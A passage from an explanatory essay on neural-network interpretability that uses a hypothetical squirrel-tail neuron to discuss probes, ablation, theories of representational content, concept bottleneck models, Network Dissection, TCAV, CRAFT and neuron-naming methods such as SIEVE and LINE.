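Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used categories with exact definitions, such as pieces of text that begin with the letter "b". For each letter, they took the most specific neuron that was active on at least 70% of the matching pieces. Only 5% of these neurons closely matched their letter. The neuron for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so roughly "the letter near the start" would describe it better. One rule describing this neuron scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A feature's label can therefore pass an ordinary test on new examples and still be wrong about a large share of cases.

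### Decoding and use

Precision and recall measure how well an observer can infer a concept from a neuron's activation. A more powerful way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the picture shows a bushy tail. If the probe succeeds, the concept can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

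Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for small round ears and one for bushy tails. The ear neuron has an outgoing weight of 2 to the squirrel score, and the tail neuron's outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can predict tails perfectly from the tail neuron, but switching that neuron off doesn't change the squirrel score on any picture. People can see bushy tails in a picture, so a strong enough probe could even decode them from the raw pixels, before the network has computed anything.

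*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the information an activation carries, which depends on its upstream causes, from how the network uses it, which depends on its downstream effects. Researchers study use by changing the activation and recording what happens to the output. Switching off part of a network in this way is called ablation.

In his aircraft study, Sharma blurred the part of the picture that activated a feature and compared the effect with that of blurring a random part. This can show that the region matters, but it can't isolate the feature, because blurring the landing gear also removes everything else in that region. So he also set the feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions in the layer, and passed the changed activations on through the network. He did the same to a random feature for comparison.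 He also ran the sparse autoencoder without setting any feature to zero, because its imperfect reconstruction of the activations could change the scores by itself. Sharma concludes that the features are partly interpretable and relevant to the classes, and that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features and regions.

That spread makes a negative result hard to interpret. If two neurons both detect tails, switching off one may barely affect the output, even though the network would do badly with both switched off.

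### Tail, or fluffy texture behind an animal?

Suppose that in every training picture, "bushy tail" and "fluffy texture behind an animal" are both true or both false. Any neuron then has the same precision and recall for both descriptions on those pictures. But only the second description is true of a photograph of a rabbit with a feather duster behind it. If the neuron is active on this photograph, we could say that it has mistaken a duster for a tail, or that it has correctly detected a fluffy texture. Philosophers have several theories of what determines a state's content, meaning what the state represents.

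According to causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it. The main difficulty is that most states have several kinds of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a brain state that dogs cause, and that a fox can also cause in poor light. The fox has produced an error if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog or fox". The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty widely known in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

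One solution is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the fox. But even in good light, the dog causes a pattern of light on the retina, which then causes the brain state, and the theory doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the pattern. It also doesn't explain why a tail neuron represents a tail rather than a pattern of pixels.

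Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct cases. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. On this view, the neuron's response to a duster is an error if dusters activate it only because tails do. But critics point out that the theory has trouble with things the system can't tell apart. People once thought that the minerals jadeite and nephrite were a single substance called jade. Each would trigger the same state, and neither link depends one-sidedly on the other. Our two descriptions of the tail neuron raise a similar problem.

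In functional theories, what a state represents depends on why the state exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that supporters usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If rabbits survive more often because they have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, those neurons have the function of registering dogs. Training could serve as the selection process for a network, because a neuron keeps weights that helped lower the error.

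Critics reply that rabbits would survive just as well if they froze at anything that looks like a dog, so selection may have favoured detecting look-alikes. Defenders answer that dogs, unlike look-alikes, eat rabbits, so dogs explain the rabbits' survival. This defence is weaker for our classifier, because its training depended only on whether the scores matched the labels, and the fluffy texture predicted the labels as well as tails did. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* raises a related doubt about language models. It argues that features in a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training on human feedback redirects them towards human beliefs.

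Theories that rely on history also have the odd consequence that two identical networks could differ in whether their neurons have a function. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact copy of a human being. Similarly, a random number generator might happen to produce exactly the weights of our trained network. This copy would give the same scores as the original on every picture, but it would have no training history that could give its neurons a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that such a copy has no settled content at first, but thinks it can acquire some later by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

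Use-based theories say that a state's content depends on what the rest of the system does with it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains why many philosophers want this condition: smoke carries information about fire, but a system represents fire only if it uses the smoke to find out about fire. The later layers of our network use the tail neuron to raise the squirrel score, but they would do the same if the neuron represented fluffy texture or "squirrel". Many philosophers therefore combine the conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a version with three conditions: the state carries information about something, the system uses it, and the state can be wrong.

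Allowing for error is difficult. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) describes a dilemma for Fred Dretske's view that states get their functions through learning. If a state represents only what it matched perfectly during learning, its content is definite, but real learners are never that accurate. Our neuron, with a precision of 0.60, wouldn't represent tails at all. If a looser match is enough, the neuron could represent tails, but it also loosely matches fur, squirrels and trees, and the theory doesn't determine which of the four it represents.

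Buckner proposes instead that a state represents whatever the system would track more accurately by detecting and correcting its own prediction errors. This gives a reason to call some responses mistakes, but he developed it for whole agents that keep learning, and a classifier whose weights no longer change doesn't correct its errors. If we resumed training, a picture of a rabbit and a duster labelled "rabbit" would weaken the neuron's response to dusters. But a picture of a squirrel with its tail behind a tree would train the neuron to respond even when no tail is visible, so further training might turn it into a squirrel detector.

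None of these theories clearly settles what the tail neuron represents. Experiments can still show how the neuron responds to dusters, foxes and shaved squirrels, which is enough for many practical purposes. But saying that the network was *wrong* about the tail assumes that the neuron was supposed to represent tails.

### From particular squirrels to a general idea

Philosophers have long asked how anyone gets a general idea from particular examples. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. A general idea of a squirrel has the same problem, because we see every squirrel in a particular pose and light, and from a particular distance.

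In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks show how Locke could have been right. Each picture corresponds to a point in a space of possible activations. At the pixel level, the distance between two pictures can depend more on pose than on the animal, as with the Samoyeds and the white wolf. The regions for cats and dogs are therefore tangled together, like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer slightly reduces the effect of position, size and angle on these distances, until a flat boundary can separate the regions. The general idea of a cat is then a whole region, and it doesn't have to look like any particular cat. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

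He credits it to these networks' depth, shared filters and pooling layers. His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, extends the argument well beyond vision. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, he claims that suitably built and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental abilities.

Buckner's account explains how a tail detector could cope with different poses, but he acknowledges that it does not show the detector has learned the human concept of a bushy tail. Concepts in the full sense require an objective standard of correct use and agreement between people. He sets that problem aside and deals only with the categories an individual system forms. A network could become very tolerant of changes in pose and lighting and still group tails with dusters.

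### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

If all good learners ended up with the same concepts, there would be less reason to worry about such mismatches. Two hypotheses give some reason to expect this. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations become more alike because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that the world's structure favours certain high-level summaries, so many different learners, including people, will come to use roughly the same ones.

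Landau and Keren explain that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from comparing how similar the same inputs are in different networks. Suppose two squirrel pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to a rabbit picture in one network, and 0.8 and 0.2 in another. The networks organise these pictures in much the same way, even if no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement increased with the networks' size and performance, even between image networks and text networks.

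One objection is that larger networks also have more opportunities to match by chance, as Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed. According to Landau and Keren, many of the reported effects disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, though some agreement about local, task-relevant structure remained. Landau and Keren themselves object that similarity doesn't determine content. Two networks could agree perfectly about which pictures are alike while both responded to fluffy textures and neither responded to tails. Networks could also agree with each other without agreeing with people.

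Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that machines have concepts for which humans have no words, so people will need new ones. If they are right, labelling a feature with the nearest familiar word will often mislead.

Zhang and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B give some support to both sides. Many of the features formed a sensible hierarchy that nobody had labelled, with features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. Where a feature had a fairly specific feature above it, 70% of the pairs were related in this way. But only 0.3% of the human categories they tested led to a feature that led back to the same category. Some combinations of features were close to familiar ideas without matching any common word, such as one that covered "add", "insert" and "delete". The results suggest that networks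 and people can share the broad layout of a subject while drawing many of the boundaries in different places, although sparse autoencoders may divide things up differently from the network itself.

### What if we label the tail directly?

Developers can give a network human concepts directly by using a concept bottleneck model. The first part of the model predicts which concepts from a list chosen by people, such as "bushy tail" and "long ears", appear in the picture. The second part uses only those predictions to name the animal. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) note in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that this requires extra labels, which are expensive for large datasets with many concepts.

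In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that introduced the name, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species. The networks first predicted attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then used these to predict the species. This design lets a person correct a wrong attribute and have the network recalculate the species.

Even with the extra labels, a unit may not learn the concept it is meant to detect. In the bird experiment, the attribute labels for individual birds were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. If we labelled squirrels this way, a squirrel with its tail behind a tree would still be labelled as having a bushy tail, and the tail unit could predict every label correctly by recognising the face. Even with perfect labels, "bushy tail" and "fluffy texture behind an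 animal" would still apply to the same training pictures. The labels would separate them only if someone included pictures where just one applies, such as the rabbit with the duster.

Concept units can also carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the tail unit gives 0.92 for most fox squirrels and 0.98 for most grey squirrels. Both numbers mean "bushy tail present", so a person who checked the unit would find it accurate. But the second part of the network can learn to treat anything above 0.95 as a grey squirrel. The explanation "it has a bushy tail" would then be true of both animals but leave out how the network told them apart. A person who corrected the unit by setting it to 1 would also unintentionally push the prediction towards "grey squirrel".

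Leakage is especially likely when both parts train together, because the error in the species prediction also adjusts the tail unit, strengthening any differences in its output that help predict the species. It can also happen when the concept part trains first, because the unit's output may be closer to 0 or 1 for some kinds of squirrel than for others. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but it can reduce accuracy, and a combination of rounded units may still carry extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the obvious remedies did not fully prevent leakage.

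## Do trained networks contain tail detectors?

Nobody assigns concepts to individual neurons in an ordinary classifier, so a researcher who wants a tail detector has to search for one. They can pick a neuron and see what activates it, or take pictures of tails and see which neurons respond. Early studies mostly used the first method, judging the results by eye, and gave the impression that part detectors are common, but researchers who later counted them found fewer than those studies had suggested.

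### The pictures with the strongest response

The simplest way to look for a tail detector is to run the network on a large set of photographs, record one neuron's activation on each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. In a convolutional network, the researcher can also highlight the region where the activation peaked. If the top ten photographs all show squirrels and the highlighted region is always the tail, "bushy tail" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron detects.

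But the ten pictures that produce the strongest responses are only 0.02% of the 50,000, and they may not be typical of the pictures that activate the neuron. Suppose the neuron is active on 2,000 pictures, of which 300 show bushy tails and the rest show long-haired dogs, fur coats and dry grass. If squirrels produce the strongest responses, the top ten pictures will all show bushy tails, even though the neuron's precision is only 0.15.

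Even a neuron with no clear preference has ten pictures that activate it most. To screen out such neurons, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, divide a neuron's activation at the 99th percentile by its median activation and require a ratio of at least 10. A neuron with a ratio of 12 responds far more strongly to a few pictures than to a typical one. If the ratio is 2, the top pictures barely stand out and may have nothing in common.

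### Drawing a picture for a neuron

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, creates a new picture instead of searching through old ones. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, trace it to work by Erhan and others in 2009. The program starts from a picture such as random noise and keeps all the weights fixed. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each pixel x would change the neuron's activation a, and the program changes the pixel accordingly:

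x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Unlike in training, the weights stay the same and the picture changes. After many repetitions, the picture should contain a pattern that strongly activates the neuron.

Suppose we could directly change the inputs of the invented neuron that adds 2 times a fur input and 1.5 times a curve input. With a step size of 0.1, each step raises the fur input by 0.2 and the curve input by 0.15, which raises the activation by 0.625. The rule doesn't keep the inputs within the range found in real photographs. After 100 steps, the fur input would be 20 higher than at the start, although a very furry animal might only reach 1. Early methods that changed pixels directly often produced strange pictures that were hard to interpret, so later ones added restrictions, such as shifting the picture slightly between steps. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google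 published DeepDream, example code that made pictures of this kind widely known. More recent methods adjust the text prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the results look more like photographs.

A visualisation is useful if it helps people predict how a neuron will respond to new pictures. Borowski and others found in 2021 that natural images helped people make these predictions better than synthetic ones did. In 2023, Zimmermann and others reported that larger vision models were no easier to interpret by this measure. Geirhos and others showed in the same year that someone can alter a network so that a neuron's visualisation has nothing to do with how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

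These results predate methods that use image generators, which may produce more realistic pictures. A more realistic picture would still show only what activates the neuron most, so we would learn nothing from it about the dogs and fur coats in the example above.

### Network Dissection

Judging every neuron by eye also takes a lot of time. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled pictures instead. It merges several collections in which people had outlined what the pictures contain, mostly down to the pixel. The labels include objects, materials, textures and colours, as well as 234 kinds of object part.

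The program runs the network on all the pictures and finds the activation level that each neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of each picture and marks the regions above that level. It calculates the intersection over union between the marked regions and the outlines of each concept over the whole collection. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

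The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the regions the neuron marks and the outlined tails each cover 100,000 pixels in total, an overlap of 7,700 pixels is enough to reach it, since 7,700 / (200,000 − 7,700) = 0.04. That means 92% of the area the neuron marks could lie outside the tails. This overlap is still far greater than chance, since a neuron that marked 0.5% of positions at random would overlap with the tails by only about 500 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

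They checked the program's names on AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in a version trained on scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 neurons had a human-written description that raters accepted. For those neurons, raters accepted 71% of the program's names, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some mismatches are unavoidable because the program can only choose names in its collection. If nobody had outlined tails, it would have to give a tail neuron another name or none.

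The same method can test whether single neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. Randomly rotating a layer's activations replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons in that layer. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same scores as before. If concepts were equally easy to find in most mixtures, the rotated layer should match as many concepts as the original. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the rotated version matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. A search for a tail detector is therefore much more likely to succeed among individual neurons than among random mixtures, although a carefully chosen mixture could be better still.

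### Aeroplanes, ski resorts and kitchens

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG16 trained to name 365 kinds of scene. This time a second network outlined the concepts. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The neurons two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more kinds of part (25), which fits the idea that networks assemble objects from parts.

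One neuron in the last of these layers responded to aeroplanes. The training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but never "aeroplane", so the network learned this feature without a label for it, as it would have to learn a tail detector. The neuron was bad at tracing the outlines of aeroplanes, with an intersection over union of only 0.09, but fairly good at detecting whether one was present. When the researchers used it alone, with a simple cutoff, to separate ImageNet's aeroplane categories from all the others, it reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

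They also switched such neurons off to test whether the network uses them. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the 20 most important neurons it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing. Its accuracy over all 365 categories hardly changed. With only those 20 of the layer's 512 neurons, it still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. The pattern was similar for the other categories.

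The neurons that matched concepts most closely tended to be important for many categories, while those that helped with only one were usually harder to interpret. If this also holds for animals, a detector for long fur, which many mammals have, may be easier to recognise than a detector for a tail that only squirrels have.

Part-specific neurons can also form without labels. The 2020 study examined a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens from unlabelled photographs. One of its middle layers contained 41 neurons that matched object parts and 19 that matched whole objects. These neurons help to draw the parts and objects rather than detect them, since a generator has no input picture. In a similar network that generated pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels.

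### A direct test on 105 parts

The closest thing to a search for tail detectors is a study by Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects, and tested 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, including cats, dogs, cows and horses. Their main network was an AlexNet that was trained first on ImageNet's labels and then on boxes drawn around whole objects, with no parts marked at either stage.

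The test scores a neuron as a detector of a part, such as a cat's tail. Each local peak in the neuron's map counts as a detection of a tail at that place, and the height of the peak is the confidence score. The area of the picture that produces each peak is square and usually much bigger than a tail, so the researchers trained a small extra program for each pair of neuron and part to move and resize the square. A detection is correct if the resulting box and the true box have an intersection over union of at least 0.4, which for boxes of equal size means sharing at least 57% of their area.

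The grade is average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. For example, suppose the pictures contain two tails, and the neuron's three detections, ranked from most to least confident, land on a tail, an ear and the other tail. Precision is 1 at the first tail and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83, or 83 out of 100.

A single neuron might respond only to tails in certain positions, so the researchers also looked for the best combination of neurons for each part. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate combinations and keeps the ones that score best.

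They made the test easy. They gave the network only the area inside the box around the right kind of animal, plus a narrow margin, so other animals or distant bushes could not trigger a cat-tail detector and lower its score. The photographs also came from the network's training set. A part counted as having a detector if the best combination in the last convolutional layer scored above 30, a threshold the researchers call rather generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 passed.

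| Part | Best single neuron | Best combination | Neurons in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cat's ear | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Cat's tail | 2.2 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Cat's paw | 1.5 | 3.4 | 16 |
| Cow's torso | 65.2 | 78.8 | 42 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Cow's muzzle | 16.7 | 26.2 | 22 |
| Cow's tail | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6 |

Both tails scored far below 30. Cow tails scored slightly higher one layer earlier, but still only 9.5. The researchers list tails, eyes and headlights among the parts that the network represents poorly.

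Size explains some of the variation. The correlation between a part's detection score and its size relative to the whole object was 0.7. But a few fairly small parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, scored about 60, and these are also very useful for recognising the object. To measure usefulness, the researchers blacked out each part and recorded how far the score for the correct category fell. The correlation between this fall and the detection score was 0.65. Size and usefulness were also correlated with each other, at 0.87, so the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

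The low scores for tails may also reflect the difficulty of drawing boxes around them. A tail can hang straight down, curl up or disappear behind the body, so its box has no typical shape. Gonzalez-Garcia and his co-authors mention this problem for dog tails, and say there may also have been too few good examples to train the program that adjusts the boxes. Without that program, the average score of the best single neuron for each part was 6.1 instead of 19.0.

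The results are better if we ignore false alarms, with some combination of neurons finding more than half of the examples for 71 of the 105 parts. So for many parts, the network contains neurons that usually respond when the part is present (acceptable recall) but also respond to many other things (poor precision).

### What fraction of neurons respond to parts?

People had outlined only some of the parts in these photographs, so a neuron that responded to an unmarked part, such as a car door handle, would have matched none of the outlines. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran a second study that started from the neurons. For each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures that produced the strongest responses. If the highlighted regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator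 named it.

On average, 7% of the neurons, or 18 of 256, responded consistently to a part of a given object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most neurons showed no pattern that the annotators could name. Some neurons responded to different parts depending on the object. One responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

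By this method, 59 of the 105 outlined parts had a matching neuron, compared with 34 in the first study. Annotators also named 29 parts that were not in the test set, such as a bird's belly and a bicycle's spokes. The researchers attribute the higher count to the method, which tested each neuron only on the ten pictures that activated it most strongly and did not penalize false alarms on others. They suggest that earlier work found part detectors so readily because it also relied on a few strong responses.

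There may be another reason. When the researchers switched off one neuron at a time, only about 9 of the 256 clearly changed the score for a given kind of object. About 40% of those responded to a part, compared with 7% of all neurons. Someone who looked first at the neurons that matter most would therefore find part detectors much more often than someone who picked at random.

The study also compared networks trained on different tasks. Averaged over the 105 parts, the best combinations scored 24.2 in the network trained on boxes as well as labels, and 23.2 in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's labels. Labels for whole pictures were therefore enough to produce nearly all of the effect. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes scored 18.1, presumably because animal parts such as cats' heads and cows' legs are less useful for distinguishing scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

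None of the 16 kinds of object was a squirrel. A fox squirrel's tail is large for its body and easy to recognise. Both properties went with higher scores, so the results for cats and cows probably understate the chance of finding a squirrel-tail detector. ImageNet also has a category for fox squirrels, so learning the tail would help a network trained on it. But this estimate is extrapolated from other parts and other animals. AlexNet is also a very old network, and a VGG16 with the same training did slightly better, averaging 26.1.

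### Testing a direction for "bushy tail"

The combinations in the parts study pooled the separate detections of several neurons. A tail could also correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Been Kim and others, proposed a way to find and test such directions, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

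Suppose we first train a probe, a linear classifier that uses the activations of one layer to tell 100 pictures of bushy tails from 100 random pictures. The direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, v.

The next step tests whether the squirrel score depends on the direction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula. If f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a squirrel score, then the sensitivity is

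S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the squirrel score would change if the activations moved slightly in the tail direction. The TCAV score is the share of squirrel pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with two neurons, v might be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one squirrel picture is (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so strengthening the tail direction would raise the squirrel score. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 squirrel pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

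The TCAV score counts only signs, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 10. A high score can also be meaningless. The network's output for each category is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output, so the gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every picture. Any direction in that layer, even a random one, therefore has a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. We should compare the result for tails with the results for directions fitted to random sets of pictures.

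The direction also depends on the pictures the user chooses. If all 100 tails in our collection are attached to squirrels, the classifier may find a squirrel direction, which we would expect to raise the squirrel score. We would therefore want some of the tail pictures to show foxes, and some of the comparison pictures to show squirrels with their tails hidden. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reports evidence that its vectors corresponded to the intended concepts.

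### Splitting activations into parts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) looks for a network's concepts automatically. It takes pictures that the network assigns to one category, cuts them into crops, and records a layer's activations for each crop. It then approximates all of these activations by combining a small set of directions, using only positive amounts of each.

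Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the method finds the directions (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A crop with activations (6, 3, 2) is then two parts of the first direction and one part of the second. If crops with a lot of the first direction all show tails, we might call that direction a tail concept. The method doesn't allow negative amounts, so it can't represent a crop as "a whole squirrel minus its head", and this encourages directions that correspond to parts.

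*Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI* (teaching materials, Politecnico di Torino, 2024) describes three further features of CRAFT. It can extract concepts from several layers, which helps to find the layer that represents a concept best. It can trace a concept back to the pixels to show where it appears in a picture. It also measures each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which divide the variance in a score among its causes. If a squirrel score equals 3 times the amount of tail plus the amount of grass, and we vary both amounts independently and equally, the tail accounts for 9/10 of the variance and the grass for 1/10.

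*CRAFT* argues that heatmaps show which pixels mattered for a decision but not which features the network detected there. An interview published by Brown University (2023) gives the example of a picture of an astronaut that a classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap highlighted a region in the middle of the picture. The CRAFT method indicated that the most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people may wear when they clear snow. People named these concepts by looking at the crops, so this explanation of the mistake depends on their judgement. In tests of whether explanations help people understand a model, *CRAFT* reports a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

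### The fox squirrel page

We can look up the fox squirrel on Serre Lab's public website, the *LENS Project*, which applies CRAFT to a ResNet-50. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the site shows up to ten concepts, each with a synthetic picture and crops of photographs that activate it. A concept with an importance of 30% contributes 30% of the category's total score, summed over all the pictures that the network assigned to that category. Serre Lab's *LENS Method* counts a concept as important if it is the largest contributor for at least ten pictures.

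People have to decide from the synthetic pictures and crops whether any concept on the fox squirrel page is a tail, because the importance scores can't show this. That judgment carries all the risks described above, and they then have to test it on other pictures.

LENS also examines only the last layer before the scores. This makes importance easy to calculate, because each concept's contribution is a simple product. But neural collapse makes this layer a poor place to look for a tail detector, and a detector in the middle of the network might not appear on the page.

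### Naming a neuron and testing the name

Recent methods use language models and image generators to suggest names for neurons and then check them. SIEVE, the method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, starts with the 20 pictures that activate a neuron most, crops them to the active region and groups the crops. For each group, a network trained on pictures and text picks the two best-fitting names from a list. An image generator then draws new pictures for each name, and SIEVE counts how many activate the neuron above the level that only 1% of real photographs reach.

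In one case, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed reasonable names for a neuron in an 18-layer ResNet, based on the pictures that activated it most. In the second step, only 26% of the generated beards activated the neuron, compared with 98% of the curly coats. The photographs alone could not have shown that the first name was wrong.

For a ResNet-50, the names from SIEVE activated their neurons 86.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. But the 86.3% covers only the names left after SIEVE discarded those that scored below the initial average. Without the verification step, the average was 72.9%. The result also depends on how well the generator can imitate the pictures the network usually sees. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the average was 75.5%.

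Ji and colleagues also describe a neuron in the ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. When they switched it off, accuracy fell mostly for cat categories. AlexNet scored only 5.6 on cats' eyes in the parts study, so a newer network can have a single neuron that detects a part AlexNet handled badly. This one example can't show how common such neurons are.

LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, repeats the cycle. It begins with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet categories, five of which activate the neuron strongly. In each round, a language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new name, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The name's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general name based on the best three. One neuron's name was "pool table" at first, but pictures of "weightlifting" activated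 it more, and the final step produced "physical exercise". A method that chooses from a fixed list could have found these names only if they were on the list.

LINE's names for 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 scored 0.97 on a benchmark where 1 means that generated pictures of the named concept always activate the neuron more than comparison pictures do, and 0.5 is chance. The next best method scored 0.88. Zaigrajew and his co-authors also measured how closely each neuron's activation followed the similarity between a picture and the neuron's name, as judged by another network. The average correlation was only about 0.08, though this was still the highest of the four methods. A low correlation is partly to be expected, since most pictures have nothing to do with any one name. But it also means that a name can describe a neuron's strongest responses almost perfectly and explain very little of its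 other activity.

Another problem with generated pictures is that a generator asked for a bushy tail will probably draw a squirrel with it, so a neuron that responds to squirrels' faces or to any fluffy texture could pass the test. LINE's evaluation includes a check that would help, in which another image model edits the named thing out of a picture and the researchers measure how far the neuron's activation falls. For "bushy tail", this is nearly the same as the test with the shaved squirrel.

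## Why can the makers not simply read the weights?

The people who made a trained network can look up any weight, record every activation for any picture, and repeat the whole calculation. If someone asks why the network labelled a photograph "squirrel", they can list every multiplication and addition that led to the score. But the words "tail", "ear" and "grass" appear nowhere in that list. A typical line would give the output of neuron 212 (0.83), the weight from it to neuron 88 in the next layer (0.37), and their product (0.31).

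The makers have no description of what the weights are for. Running the network on more pictures helps, but nobody can try every possible picture. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a VGG16 picture has 256 possible values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. The weights are a far shorter description of what the network does with all of them. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives this as a reason to study the weights. Programmers can understand a program by reading its code, without running it on every possible input.

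### A program without variable names

Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. Programmers write code with names such as "tail_length", and a compiler turns it into instructions for a processor, usually without the names. To work out what the compiled program does, someone has to decide which parts of memory make up each variable, and then what each variable stands for. In a network, the activations are like the memory and the weights are like the instructions.

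The network is harder to read than the compiled program in one respect, because gradient descent never used any names. The program's author could tell us whether we had guessed the original names correctly, but nobody can check our guesses about the network in that way.

A weight means little until we know what the neurons it connects respond to, just as y = x + 5 means little until we know what x and y are. Suppose a weight of 2 connects neuron A to neuron B. If A responds to long fur and B to bushy tails, the weight means that the network counts long fur as evidence of a bushy tail. If A responds to dry grass instead, the same weight means that the network has learned a shortcut, counting dry grass as evidence of a bushy tail.

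The first layer is an exception because its weights connect neurons to pixels, and we already know what a pixel is. We can draw a first-layer neuron's 27 weights as a tiny coloured picture, which might show a dark-to-light edge. Olah gives this as the reason researchers often look at the weights of the first layer but not those of later ones, in his slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*.

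Mistakes in naming neurons also add up. Suppose each name is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Interpreting one weight takes two correct names, and both would be right 81% of the time. All the names would be right 59% of the time for a chain of five neurons, and 31% of the time for a neuron and ten of its inputs. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, since a researcher who has wrongly named one neuron "fur" is more likely to wrongly name the next one "tail". Polysemantic neurons make mistakes more likely, because no single name is right for them.

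### Many neurons at once

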